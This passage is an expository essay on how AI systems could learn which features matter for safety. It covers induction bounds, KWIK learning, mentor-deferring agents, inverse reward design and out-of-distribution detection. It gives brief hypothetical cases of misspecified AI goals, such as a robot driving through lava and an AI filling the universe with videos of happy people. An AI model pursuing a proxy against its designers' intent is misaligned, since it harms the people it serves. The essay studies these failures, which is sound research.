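*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a bound that shows how far more data could make up for this when the sequence has no randomness. The learner's error at each step is the probability it gave to outcomes that didn't happen, and these errors add up to at most ln(1/w), where w is the weight it originally gave to the true rule. The bound is about 1,386 for a 2,000-bit rule, and about 2,079 in a language that makes the rule 1,000 bits longer. Since each error is at most 1, a learner could get all 100 photographs wrong without exceeding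 either bound. Over a million photographs, its average error could be at most about 0.002 in either language.

But a million photographs of the same kind wouldn't help with the tanks. If every tank is in the sun and every empty forest is under cloud, then "tank", "sunny day" and "bright picture" all predict every label correctly, and their relative weights never change. The bound only guarantees good predictions about the sequence the learner actually sees. If a tank then appears under cloud, the learner may mislabel it and still be within the bound. In practice, nobody can compute Solomonoff's prior exactly, and Neth shows that computable approximations to it don't always converge on the same predictions.

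Someone therefore has to choose the language, or the system has to learn one. Designers who choose a language with short words for tanks and people have supplied some knowledge of what matters, even if they don't see it that way.

### The frozen brain

"Tank" is at least a category that an engineer could define without discussing ethics. The cryonically suspended brain that the programmers forgot is a harder test. Here are some fairly simple rules that fit their examples, in which Alice is a person and rocks and shoes aren't:

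| Rule | Verdict on the frozen brain |
|---|---|
| Talks | Not a person |
| Is warm and walks on two legs | Not a person |
| Has a human face | Not a person |
| Contains human DNA | Person |

The rules disagree, so a system that had all four on its list would ask, even though the brain resembles a rock on so many measures. But the DNA rule is short only in a language with words for biology. In a language for describing camera images, it would be extremely long. Even if "contains human DNA" were only 10 bits longer than "talks", a system with only those two rules would assign a 99.9 percent probability to the brain not being a person.

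The DNA rule also raises the question for a bad reason. Hair contains human DNA, so the same rule would make the system ask about hair on a barbershop floor. People hesitate over the brain because somebody might, in some sense, still be in there and might one day wake up. That consideration had no effect on the training labels because it doesn't arise for objects like shoes. Arbital describes new philosophical considerations that can "swoop in" and decide a case even though they played no role in earlier ones.

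A tank classifier with a decent vocabulary will probably have the intended rule on its list. The intended rule for "person" may be long even in an excellent biologist's vocabulary, because it depends on what people care about and why. The system might still ask about the brain, but only if some cruder rule classifies it differently from the others.

### Alice, Bob and the pair of kings

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the system could not first learn what people care about by looking for the simplest explanation of how they behave. Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simple explanations.

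Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants, and the planner p turns those wants into actions, with all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's behavior, or policy, π, so p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose the system already knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. The system then only has to split π into p and R.

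Unfortunately, some absurd splits also work:

- The person wants nothing at all, and the planner produces the same behavior whatever the reward is.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants to do anything except what they do, and is perfectly irrational.

A short program can construct each of these from the policy, so none of them is much longer than the shortest split. Reversing both parts of the sensible split gives another rival. If the reversed planner −p is given by −p(R) = p(−R), then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The reversed split produces identical behavior but gives the person exactly opposite wants, and its description is only slightly longer.

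Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate reversed wants with a poker game. Alice has a full house with three kings, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. Either she wants the money and trusts the odds, or she believes from Bob's confidence that he has the tens and hopes to seduce him by letting him win a lot of money. Most people would watch Alice in other situations to find out which, but they would interpret her behavior using assumptions about how people think. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that people must share some of them because they often agree about who is being irrational.

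The argument has two limits. First, it applies only to "reasonable" languages, in which the short constructions really are short, because description lengths in two languages can differ by an arbitrarily large constant. Second, Armstrong and Mindermann show that the absurd splits are about as short as any, but they only conjecture that the sensible split is much longer. Their evidence is that human irrationality is detailed. Irrelevant numbers, like the last digits of a social security number, affect how much people will pay for things, and a sensible split would have to specify why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But human behavior is just as detailed, and a person's real wants and biases could be the shortest way to generate it. The conjecture would then be false, though the reversed split would still be almost as short as the sensible one.

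Later work supports the general worry. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines the most common models of how wants lead to behavior and notes that several reward functions typically fit the same policy. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers agents whose patience depends on how far away the choice is. Such an agent might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Observing these agents doesn't reveal enough about their reward function to identify the best policy for them.

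This may matter less than it seems for a system that flags ambiguous cases, because such a system only needs to have the right explanation on its list, not choose it. If the sensible split is on the list, its reverse will probably be there too, and the system can ask Alice whether she wants the money or Bob. But if the conjecture is right, the sensible split could be so far down the list that Alice has to choose among explanations that make no sense.

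Alice's answer is also behavior, so if she says "the money", every split predicted that answer, including the one on which she wants the opposite. To learn anything from her, the system has to assume that she usually means what she says. This is a modest assumption for a task AI, and the designers can build it in before the system asks its first question, without knowing what Alice wants.

### Happy humans and the moons of Jupiter

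Armstrong is more hopeful about simplicity when the system also has a good model of the world. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he imagines an AI that has learned from videos of happy people, with videos of sad people as the bad examples. The best-fitting explanation is that the videos themselves are what counts, and an AI that acted on it would fill the universe with videos of happy people. The explanation that there are real humans who are sometimes happy and sometimes sad fits slightly worse, but Armstrong ranks it far above any explanation involving stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons.

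If he is right, what the designers meant is near the top of the list, and asking them whether they meant the videos or the people could separate it from its main rival. Soares's programmers would then hear about brains and puppets in the first week. They could also define human happiness by pointing at some happy humans instead of writing an enormous definition.

Armstrong calls this a strong belief and says he has "not proven this result." The belief is compatible with his work with Mindermann, because he doesn't expect simplicity to put the right explanation first. The description language here is the AI's own model of the world. A model that predicts the world well probably needs a compact way to represent people, for the same reason it needs one for planets. In that case, much of the knowledge of what matters comes from data about people.

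Christiano, commenting on Arbital's account of the tank problem, also isn't worried about the learning part. He suggests that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a human would say about two proposed ways of classifying a new image. His concern is whether the system is motivated to ask.

But many explanations may rank near the top of the list. In Armstrong's own example, each picture shows one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. Hundreds of features could explain the labels equally well, including the upper left curve of a single zero. People narrow these down to two, the top digit and the bottom digit, by using their own judgment of which features are important.

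Happiness has the same problem. "Humans who smile", "humans who feel pleasure" and "humans whose lives are going the way they want" all describe real humans, and all are far simpler than a theory about Jupiter's moons. They mostly coincide in ordinary videos of happy people, but they differ for somebody on heroin. A system that included only one of these readings in its list would ask about the puppets but not about the heroin.

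## A learner that asks whenever its hypotheses disagree

A system that keeps only one reading of "happy" won't recognize a person on heroin as an ambiguous case. A cautious designer could instead have the system keep every hypothesis that fits the examples, act when they all agree, and ask a person whenever any two disagree. The system would never have to judge which disagreements are important, so it seems to need no knowledge of what matters.

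Li, Littman and Walsh formalized this idea as KWIK learning, named after the initials of their 2008 paper, *Knows What It Knows*.

### The rules of the game

KWIK learning works like a game against an opponent. Both sides know the set of hypotheses, H. The opponent secretly picks one of them as the true rule, and each round then goes as follows:

1. The opponent presents a case, and may choose it to make the learner's job as hard as possible.
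2. The learner either predicts the answer or outputs ⊥, which means "I don't know".
3. If the learner outputs ⊥, it receives the answer.
4. If it predicts and is wrong by more than a tolerance ε, it loses the whole game.

A single wrong prediction, even in a billion rounds, is enough for the learner to lose. To succeed, it must keep its probability of losing below a small number δ. It must also keep the number of times it outputs "I don't know" below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. Most learning theory is less strict and only limits how often the learner is wrong.

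Li and colleagues illustrate this with a traveler who is learning what different roads cost. Each road's cost is a weighted sum of three numbers that describe it, but the traveler doesn't know the weights. Suppose a road described by (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one described by (1, 0, 0) costs 1. A road described by (0, 1, 1) must then cost 2, because it is the first road minus the second. The cost of (0, 0, 1) could still be anything, so a KWIK learner outputs ⊥. A learner that instead settled on plausible weights, such as 1 for each number, would predict a cost of 1 and, if the road were actually free, might never find out.

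When H is finite and the answers contain no errors, a simple method works. For each new case, the learner checks what every remaining hypothesis predicts. If they all agree, it gives that answer. If they don't, it asks and then discards every hypothesis that got the case wrong.

Each query removes at least one hypothesis, because the answer can't match both sides of a disagreement. The true rule always survives. So a learner that starts with N hypotheses makes at most N − 1 queries, because by then only the true rule is left and no disagreement is possible. For the four number rules, the limit is three.

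The limit depends on how much the learner knows about the rule beforehand. In another example from Li and colleagues, a bar has one customer who starts fights and another who prevents them, and the learner has to predict which crowds will fight. With 20 customers, there are 1,048,576 possible crowds, and a learner that memorized outcomes might have to ask about every one. But there are only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so 379 queries are enough. The learner saves more than a million queries because somebody told it that only two people matter, without saying which two.

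### A million burritos

Burritos are a harder case. Suppose each one has or lacks 20 features, such as being fully cooked, containing no ricin and sitting on a white plate. A burrito is safe exactly when it has every feature in some unknown subset of these. There are 2^20 possible subsets, including the empty set, which would make every burrito safe. If every good burrito the designers provide as an example has all 20 features, all of these subsets fit the examples.

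Now suppose new burritos arrive in order of how many features they have, and the person rejects each one the learner asks about. The first burrito has none of the features. The empty set accepts it and every other set rejects it, so the learner asks. The person says no, which eliminates the empty set. The 20 burritos with one feature each come next, then the 190 with two, and so on.

By the time any particular burrito arrives, the person has already rejected every burrito that had only some of its features. Those answers eliminated every smaller set that would have accepted it. The only remaining set that accepts it is the one containing exactly its features, since every other remaining set requires something it lacks. So the learner has to ask again, and the answer eliminates just one set. This continues until the person has rejected every possible burrito except the one with all 20 features:

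1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + … + 20 = 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 queries

A cleverer method wouldn't help a learner that must never be wrong, because at every step both answers are still possible.

If the learner knows which three features could matter, there are only 2^3 = 8 combinations of them. It makes seven queries, one about the burrito with none of the three features, three about the burritos with one, and three about the burritos with two. There are 1,140 ways to choose three features out of 20, so 11 yes/no answers are enough to identify the three that could matter. Those answers contain only knowledge of what matters, since they don't settle whether any of the three features is necessary, but they save the learner over a million questions.

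The cases deliberately arrive in an order that is unfavorable to the learner. A learner that could choose its own cases would need only 20 queries, by asking about burritos that each lack one feature. If the person rejects a burrito that isn't fully cooked but has every other feature, cooking is necessary. This approach requires the learner to make or describe burritos that differ in exactly one respect.

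A learner can instead guess "unsafe" whenever its hypotheses disagree. Li and colleagues note that for rules of this kind with n features, this learner makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need exponentially many queries. The guessing learner accepts a burrito only if it has every feature that all the known safe burritos share, much like a conservative concept, so it never serves an unsafe one. Each time it makes a mistake, it rejects a safe burrito and learns that at least one feature isn't necessary. If it starts with a safe burrito that has all 20 features, it can make at most 20 mistakes.

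But Li and colleagues' comparison assumes that the learner receives the right answer whenever it makes a mistake. In a kitchen, a person would have to inspect the discarded burritos, and with the unkind order that could again mean over a million inspections. Without these inspections, the system would keep throwing away good food.

### The rule that nobody listed

The N − 1 proof requires the true rule to be in H. Otherwise, the surviving hypotheses could all be wrong in the same way. For example, if the designers' 20 features don't include "contains no radioactive iodine", every hypothesis can accept a radioactive burrito, and the learner then serves it without asking. The learner can discover that its list is inadequate if an answer contradicts every remaining hypothesis, but it only receives answers when it asks.

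Jessica Taylor, the lead author of MIRI's agenda on machine learning, calls this one of the main problems with KWIK in a talk that became MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. She argues that the real world won't be among the learner's hypotheses, because each hypothesis has to fit inside the learner. The known methods also work only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as short lists or weighted sums of a few variables. A later version of KWIK relaxes the requirement that the true rule be in the set. But Taylor and colleagues point out that the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of variables, even when every hypothesis is a weighted sum.

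Human inconsistency increases the number of queries the learner needs. If a person's answer to a given question is like the flip of a weighted coin, Li and colleagues show that (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) queries are enough to estimate the coin's bias to within ε, with at most a δ probability of error. An estimate within 0.1 with a 5 percent chance of error would take 185 queries about one case. The answers also have to be independent, so the system would need to ask 185 people, or one person who doesn't remember their earlier answers.

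Taylor tried to weaken the requirement that the true rule be in the set. Let Q(f) be the probability that the system initially gives to a rule f, and P(f) the probability that it ideally should have given. The "grain of truth" condition is that, for some number k and for every rule f,

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k

With k = 100, the system may badly misjudge which rules are likely, but it must give each rule at least a hundredth of the probability that the ideal distribution gives it. You can think of Q as a mixture in which 1 percent is the ideal distribution and the other 99 percent could be anything, and the system doesn't need to know which part is the ideal one.

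This gives the designers some control over risk. Adding up the inequality over all the rules shows that the ideal probability of any accident is at most 100 times the system's own estimate. If the system keeps its estimate of ever poisoning anyone below 1 in 100,000, the ideal probability stays below 1 in 1,000. But the system has to ask about many cases that are almost certainly safe by its own estimate. Taylor reported early results suggesting that a system could perform well and avoid catastrophes under this condition in at least some settings.

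The condition is weaker than it first appears, but it still fails in the case of the radioactive burrito. If the system gives no probability to any rule that mentions radioactivity, and such a rule might be true, no value of k is large enough. A simplicity prior avoids zero probabilities, but as with the tanks, an unsuitable language can still give the intended rule far too little weight. The condition then holds only technically, and the system would have to be so cautious that it would hardly ever act.

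### Ask about everything

Yudkowsky answers the objection by letting the system ask about too much. In the Arbital article on value-laden categories, he suggests telling the system to cure cancer with as few side effects of any kind as possible, and to check the remaining ones with its operator. The category "important side effects" may need a long and complicated description. "Any side effect" includes all of those and many others, but could be far simpler to describe.

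The article compares this to a library of every possible book, which holds less information than a library with a single book. A short program can print every possible sequence of a million letters, but a program that prints one particular novel has to include most of its text.

This seems right as a point about description length. It contradicts the objection's third premise, that a safe system must give priority to the features that could change a person's verdict. A learner that asks whenever its hypotheses disagree doesn't set priorities, so it doesn't need to know which features those are. The problem for its designers is the second premise, that people will answer only a limited number of questions. At a minute per question and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need almost nine years to answer the 1,048,575 burrito queries.

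Minimizing side effects helps a great deal. Suppose one cancer drug changes only the patient's serotonin level and another changes ten things that the patient would never notice. A system that minimizes the number of side effects proposes the first drug, which the doctor rejects after one question. The system then proposes the second, which the doctor approves after ten more questions. The system finds the right drug with eleven answers, without prior information that serotonin is important.

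But perhaps every effective drug changes 5,000 measurable things. Checking them at a minute each would take 83 hours. A hospital could do that once for a new drug, but not for every patient.

A tired doctor may also read the first 100 items carefully and approve the other 4,900 unread. If one item is dangerous and the order is random, there is a 98 percent chance that the doctor approves it without looking. Putting the dangerous item near the top would solve this, but that requires knowing what matters.

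The doctor also has to understand the questions. A doctor who has never heard of a certain enzyme can't say whether a 5 percent rise in it is acceptable until the system explains what the enzyme does. The enzyme does too many things to list, so the system has to choose which to mention. Explaining the items therefore requires the selection that the system avoided when it drew up the list.

Over-caution is less of a problem when it doesn't use up human attention. The same article suggests that a simulation of a human brain could preserve enough of the brain's properties to rule out psychosis, though this would also rule out many changes that nobody would mind. The unnecessary precision takes more computing time, but the system doesn't have to ask anyone about each property.

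### An agent that respects precedent

The learners described so far only classify cases. An agent that acts also changes which cases come up next, and it may be unable to undo some of its actions. Several research groups have proved that such an agent can avoid disasters if it can hand control to a *mentor*, meaning a person or trusted system that knows how to act safely.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers many models of how the world works. It takes the most probable models until they account for a fraction β of its belief, perhaps 95 percent. It then chooses the plan whose worst result across those models is best. If the agent estimates that a mentor could do noticeably better, or if every plan has a worst case of zero, the mentor may take over.

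Cohen and Hutter prove three things about this agent:

- Its expected reward eventually comes to at least match what the mentor would get.
- The probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero over time.
- For an event E that has never happened, the probability that the agent is ever the one to cause it first is at most (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)).

In this formula, w(μ) is the probability that the agent initially gave to the true model. The constant c_E compares that probability with the weight of a doomsday model, which is identical to the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Nobody has ever served ricin, so both models fit all the evidence equally well, just as every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. If β is high enough, the agent always takes the doomsday model into account and avoids being the first to serve ricin, so its safety depends on the same kind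 of strange hypothesis that makes simplicity priors awkward.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w(μ) is 1 in 100 and c_E is 1 in 1,000, keeping the risk at or below 1 percent requires a β of 0.9999999.

This theorem doesn't require anyone to define a bad event, or even to recognize one. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor might not notice that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, yet would never carry it out. But the theorem applies equally to something new and harmless, such as the first burrito on a blue plate. The agent is cautious about blue plates until the mentor uses one. It can eventually stop asking because it can match the mentor without trying anything new, not because it has learned that plates are harmless. This may be acceptable for a task AI, since most of the burritos people want resemble earlier ones, but the approach helps less with a new kind of cancer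 drug.

The guarantee also assumes that the true model of the world is among those the agent considers, and that a program can detect the event within set limits on time and memory. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how many times the agent asks before the probability gets close to zero. Running the agent is also intractable except with very simple sets of models.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) does give rates for a simpler agent. This agent believes that rewards can fall as low as −L, although the real ones lie between 0 and 1. Once it is used to high rewards, it sees little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor for one step whenever the value it expects drops to −1 or below. To learn from the mentor, it also hands over control at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where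 γ measures how much the agent cares about later rewards.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's prospects are at least nearly as good as its best mentor's on all but about T^(2/3) of the first T steps. They also prove that the agent's own planning is never the first to trigger an event that a sufficiently short program can detect.

The random handovers alone take up much of the mentor's time. Suppose γ is 0.99, so that a reward one step later counts 99 percent as much. Around the millionth step, each handover lasts about 230 steps and the agent acts alone for about 100 steps between handovers, so the mentor is in charge about 70 percent of the time. Around the billionth step, the share is still 26 percent.

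The proof does not refer to human values, but program length again depends on the language. If the agent's language cannot describe ricin briefly and no sensor detects it, the guarantee may not cover ricin.

### Asking when nothing similar has come up

Other guarantees rely on a measure of distance instead of these models of the world. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that sees an input at each step and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent never observes that chance. Regret is the mentor's overall probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

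The first result is a proof that the task is impossible in general. If the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of steps, the worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the mentor would be perfectly safe while the agent would almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

A version of their construction shows why. The input is a random number between 0 and 1, a range split into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin flip has decided which of two actions is completely safe. The other action carries a risk that averages 1 in 40,000. If the agent makes a million decisions but asks only 1,000 questions, it never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. It therefore makes roughly 450,000 risky decisions, and its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

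To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy comes from a known set that isn't too complex. They measure a set's complexity roughly by the largest number of cases for which its policies can produce every possible combination of labels. The 2^20 burrito rules score only 20 on this measure, because they can produce every combination for the 20 burritos that each lack one feature, but not for any larger group.

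The agent keeps a weighted collection of policies and uses it to propose an action. Before acting, it looks for the most similar earlier case in which the mentor took the same action. If that case is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor. The weighted policies keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. Over T steps with n-dimensional inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret (total risk compared with the mentor) shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The regret and the share of steps with a query therefore both go to zero.

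This is less strict than KWIK, where a single mistake counts as failure. The tradeoff can be reasonable if a mistake on a familiar burrito is unlikely to hurt anyone.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that must also earn rewards, when its actions can have permanent effects and nobody resets it after a failure. Both the reward the agent loses compared with the mentor and the number of queries provably grow no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of situations, so that the agent could eventually ask about each one.

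The number of dimensions makes an enormous difference to what this promises:

| Dimensions | Growth in queries | Queries in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 32,000 |
| 3 | T^(7/8) | 178,000 |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 534,000 |
| 20 | T^(41/42) | 720,000 |
| 100 | T^(201/202) | 934,000 |

With 20 dimensions, an agent whose queries grew at this rate would have to run about 4.4 trillion (2^42) times as long to halve the share of decisions on which it asks. Plaut and colleagues call the growth "only barely sublinear" when there are many dimensions. They expect that starting with a set of existing examples could improve it significantly, because the agent wouldn't have to cover the whole space with questions.

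### Who decides that 3 mm is like 3.1 mm?

Both papers by Plaut and colleagues rely on an assumption called local generalization, which is that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation s, and let π(s) be the mentor's action there. Then for some constant L and any two situations s and s′,

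|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

Suppose s is a burrito with ricin in it and s′ is a good burrito. The mentor throws away the first and serves the second. Throwing away the poisoned burrito is safe, so the first term is 1. Serving it, as the mentor does with the good one, would be a catastrophe, so the second term is 0. The left side is therefore 1, and the distance has to be at least 1/L. The assumption holds only if the distance measure already puts poisoned burritos far from good ones.

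The agent's safety doesn't depend on burritos on blue plates being close to burritos on white ones. If they are far apart, the agent stays safe but asks the mentor about the plate. A measure of distance that leaves out an important difference can lead the agent to kill someone, while one that exaggerates a trivial difference makes it waste the mentor's time. A good measure therefore contains much of the knowledge of what matters.

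Plaut and colleagues discuss this using spots on X-rays. A spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm probably carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one should apply to the other. But if the risk rose sharply at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly rate them as similar. They reply that a more nuanced description would place the two spots far apart. That is true, but somebody would have to know about the threshold, or the system would have to learn it, before the description could include it.

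Plaut and colleagues also argue that the agent doesn't have to know L or the full description, as long as it can find the distance to the nearest relevant case it has asked about. Detecting an unfamiliar situation seems easier than describing every situation well. But the distances must still place a burrito containing ricin far from a good one, and the proof requires the agent to compute them perfectly. They compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of *out-of-distribution inputs*, meaning inputs unlike those a system was trained on, and acknowledge that nobody has one.

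The theorems therefore don't specify where the measure of similarity comes from. Designers could choose it by hand, or a system could learn it from data. Plaut notes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that researchers have widely studied how to detect unfamiliar situations in image classification, but less so in agents, where the safety problems are greatest.

Learning the measure from data only works if the data contain the necessary information. Image classifiers often tell water birds from land birds by checking for water in the background. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes comparing such a classifier with an idealized predictor that performs at least as well as any we could build. If the ideal predictor avoids the mistake, a better algorithm might too. If it makes the same mistake, the designers should work out which assumptions or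 extra data lead people to a better answer and give them to the system. With burritos, people know from a lifetime of meals that what is in the food can make them ill but the color of the plate can't.

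## Lava and unfamiliar images: which novelty gets noticed?

The agent that Plaut and colleagues describe is safe only if it can tell when a situation is unlike any it has asked about. Researchers have tried to build this ability into robots that plan routes and programs that sort images. The results depend heavily on the *representation*, the set of features used to describe the inputs, because it determines which inputs count as similar and so limits which kinds of novelty a system can detect.

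### A reward written for a world without lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward function that favors getting there quickly and staying off the grass. It doesn't penalize lava, because she never thought about it. A robot that maximizes this reward as written will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

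Their robot instead treats the reward Alice wrote, called the proxy, as evidence about the reward she wanted. It assumes she had a certain kind of place in mind and probably chose a proxy that works well there.

Each route ξ has features φ(ξ), such as how many squares of dirt, grass and lava it crosses. Its reward is the weighted sum w · φ(ξ). If the true weights are w*, the probability that Alice writes the proxy weights w̃ is

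P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average feature count of the routes the proxy would produce in the place Alice had in mind, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the probability of each possible w* from the proxy.

The place Alice imagines contains no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero for this proxy and for any other she might have written. The true lava weight is always multiplied by zero, so she would be just as likely to write this proxy if she hated lava as if she loved it. The robot learns something about dirt and grass, but its belief about lava doesn't change.

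Being uncertain isn't enough to keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose each square of dirt costs 1 point, the target is worth 20, and the robot considers three lava weights equally likely:

| Route | Lava = −10 | Lava = 0 | Lava = +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (4 dirt, 2 lava) | −4 | 16 | 36 | 16 | −4 |
| Detour (10 dirt) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A robot that maximizes average reward drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot takes the detour because it samples several sets of reward weights from its beliefs and picks the route with the highest worst-case reward.

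The robot still doesn't know that lava is dangerous. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. Cohen and Hutter's agent is similarly cautious about blue plates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to use this uncertainty to ask the designer questions. In the table, one question about lava would be enough, and Alice could answer it easily.

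Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the designers measure every route against standing still, standing still scores zero under all the weights. The robot will then move only if some route never scores below zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results by comparing each route with the average feature counts from training. They think this worked because the test maps were similar to the training maps. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, also lists comparison with baseline features as one way to plan cautiously.

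### Who gave the robot a lava sensor?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the robot on simulated grids. In the easier tests, it had a separate feature for each of the four terrain types, including lava. It went into lava less often than a robot that followed the proxy literally.

Another easy test used two sensors that always agreed during training. On the test map, lava registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. The proxy used one sensor, but a reward that used the other would have worked just as well in training. The cautious robot therefore went to a target that both sensors recognized.

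These tests assume that someone who forgot about lava still gave the robot a feature for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that "in real problems we won't have convenient access to binary indicators for what matters."

Their harder test therefore had no lava feature. The robot received 50 numbers for each square, drawn at random from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test map was 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. The researchers got a proxy reward by fitting a weighted sum of the 50 numbers to 1,000 examples of target, dirt and grass, which had rewards of 1, 0.1 and −0.2 respectively.

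The cautious robot avoided lava about as well as before. It plans for the worst case among the sets of weights that fit the training map as well as the proxy does, and some of those sets penalize squares with lava's numbers.

Every method did much worse in a variant where a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the reward used only the classifier's output. The classifier had no label for lava, so there was a good chance of it labeling at least one lava square a target. It also discarded much of the information that made lava look unusual.

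The 50 numbers helped because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had set up the simulation so that lava's numbers differed from those of the other terrains. They warn that the method would probably fail if the robot saw only amounts of red, green and blue.

To see why, suppose the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red, as in their drawings. On a screen, yellow is red plus green. If the reward is a weighted sum of the three colors, then

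reward for yellow = reward for red + reward for green

If the target is worth 1 and grass is worth −0.2, lava must be worth 1.2. Any such reward that penalizes grass makes lava better than the target. The robot has never seen lava, but it isn't uncertain about it, so worst-case planning leads the robot into the lava. Its hypotheses don't include the reward Alice wants, just as none of the hypotheses in the burrito example included radioactivity.

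So the method doesn't require anyone to know whether lava is good or bad, but it needs features that make lava stand out. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), another follow-up, also takes the features as given, whether they are written by hand or learned by another method.

### Why house numbers looked more normal than dogs

Perhaps a system could avoid choosing features by measuring how probable each input is. A generative model learns the probability density of its training data, or how closely the data cluster around each possible input. A detector can then flag any input with a low density, or likelihood. Christopher Bishop suggested this in 1994, and it seems to require no knowledge of what matters.

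Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried it with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of dogs, ships, trucks and other objects. After training a model called Glow on these photographs, they showed it pictures of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower score means that the model finds the image more likely:

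| Images shown to the model | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| Photographs it trained on | 3.386 |
| New photographs of the same kinds of object | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |
| Images of a single color | 0.589 |

Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap between house numbers and new photographs is about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore gave a typical house number roughly 2^3300 times the density of a typical new photograph. A detector based on this model would flag photographs of dogs before it flagged house numbers.

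The same thing happened when a model trained on pictures of clothing was tested on handwritten digits, and with two other kinds of generative model. Averaging five separately trained models didn't help either.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain that the house numbers "sit inside" the photographs, meaning that their pixel values have roughly the same average but vary less. Suppose a model has learned a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its density is about 0.40 at the center and 0.24 one standard deviation away, so new data that cluster tightly around the center will score higher than the model's own training data. This also explains why fading an image toward gray raised its likelihood, and why a model trained on house numbers didn't assign higher likelihood to the photographs.

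A detector could instead flag images whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is low. But what counts as typical depends on what one measures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a bell curve in 10,000 dimensions. Nearly all points drawn from it lie about 100 units from the center, so a point at the center is extremely unusual by distance. But the average of that point's coordinates is zero, and nearly every other point also has an average close to zero, so it is ordinary by that measure.

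### The same cubes, measured three ways

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that better models aren't enough. Even if a model matches the true density exactly, describing the same data differently can change which points it flags as anomalies.

Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 1 centimeter, and the probability density of edge length x is 2x. Only 1 percent of the cubes have an edge shorter than 0.1 centimeters, while 19 percent have one longer than 0.9 centimeters.

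An inspector could record each cube's edge length, the area of one face or its volume. All three contain the same information, since anyone can calculate the other two from any one of them. But density means probability per unit, so it changes with the units. If z = f(x) is the new description and f is increasing, then

density of z = density of x ÷ f′(x)

For volume, f(x) = x³ and f′(x) = 3x², so the density is 2x ÷ 3x² = 2/(3x). It is now highest for the smallest cubes. If a detector flags the 5 percent of cubes with the lowest density, the results are:

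| The inspector records | Density for a 0.1 cm cube | Density for a 0.9 cm cube | Cubes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge length | 0.2 | 1.8 | Edges under 0.22 cm |
| Face area | 1 | 1 | No basis for choosing |
| Volume | 6.7 | 0.74 | Edges over 0.97 cm |

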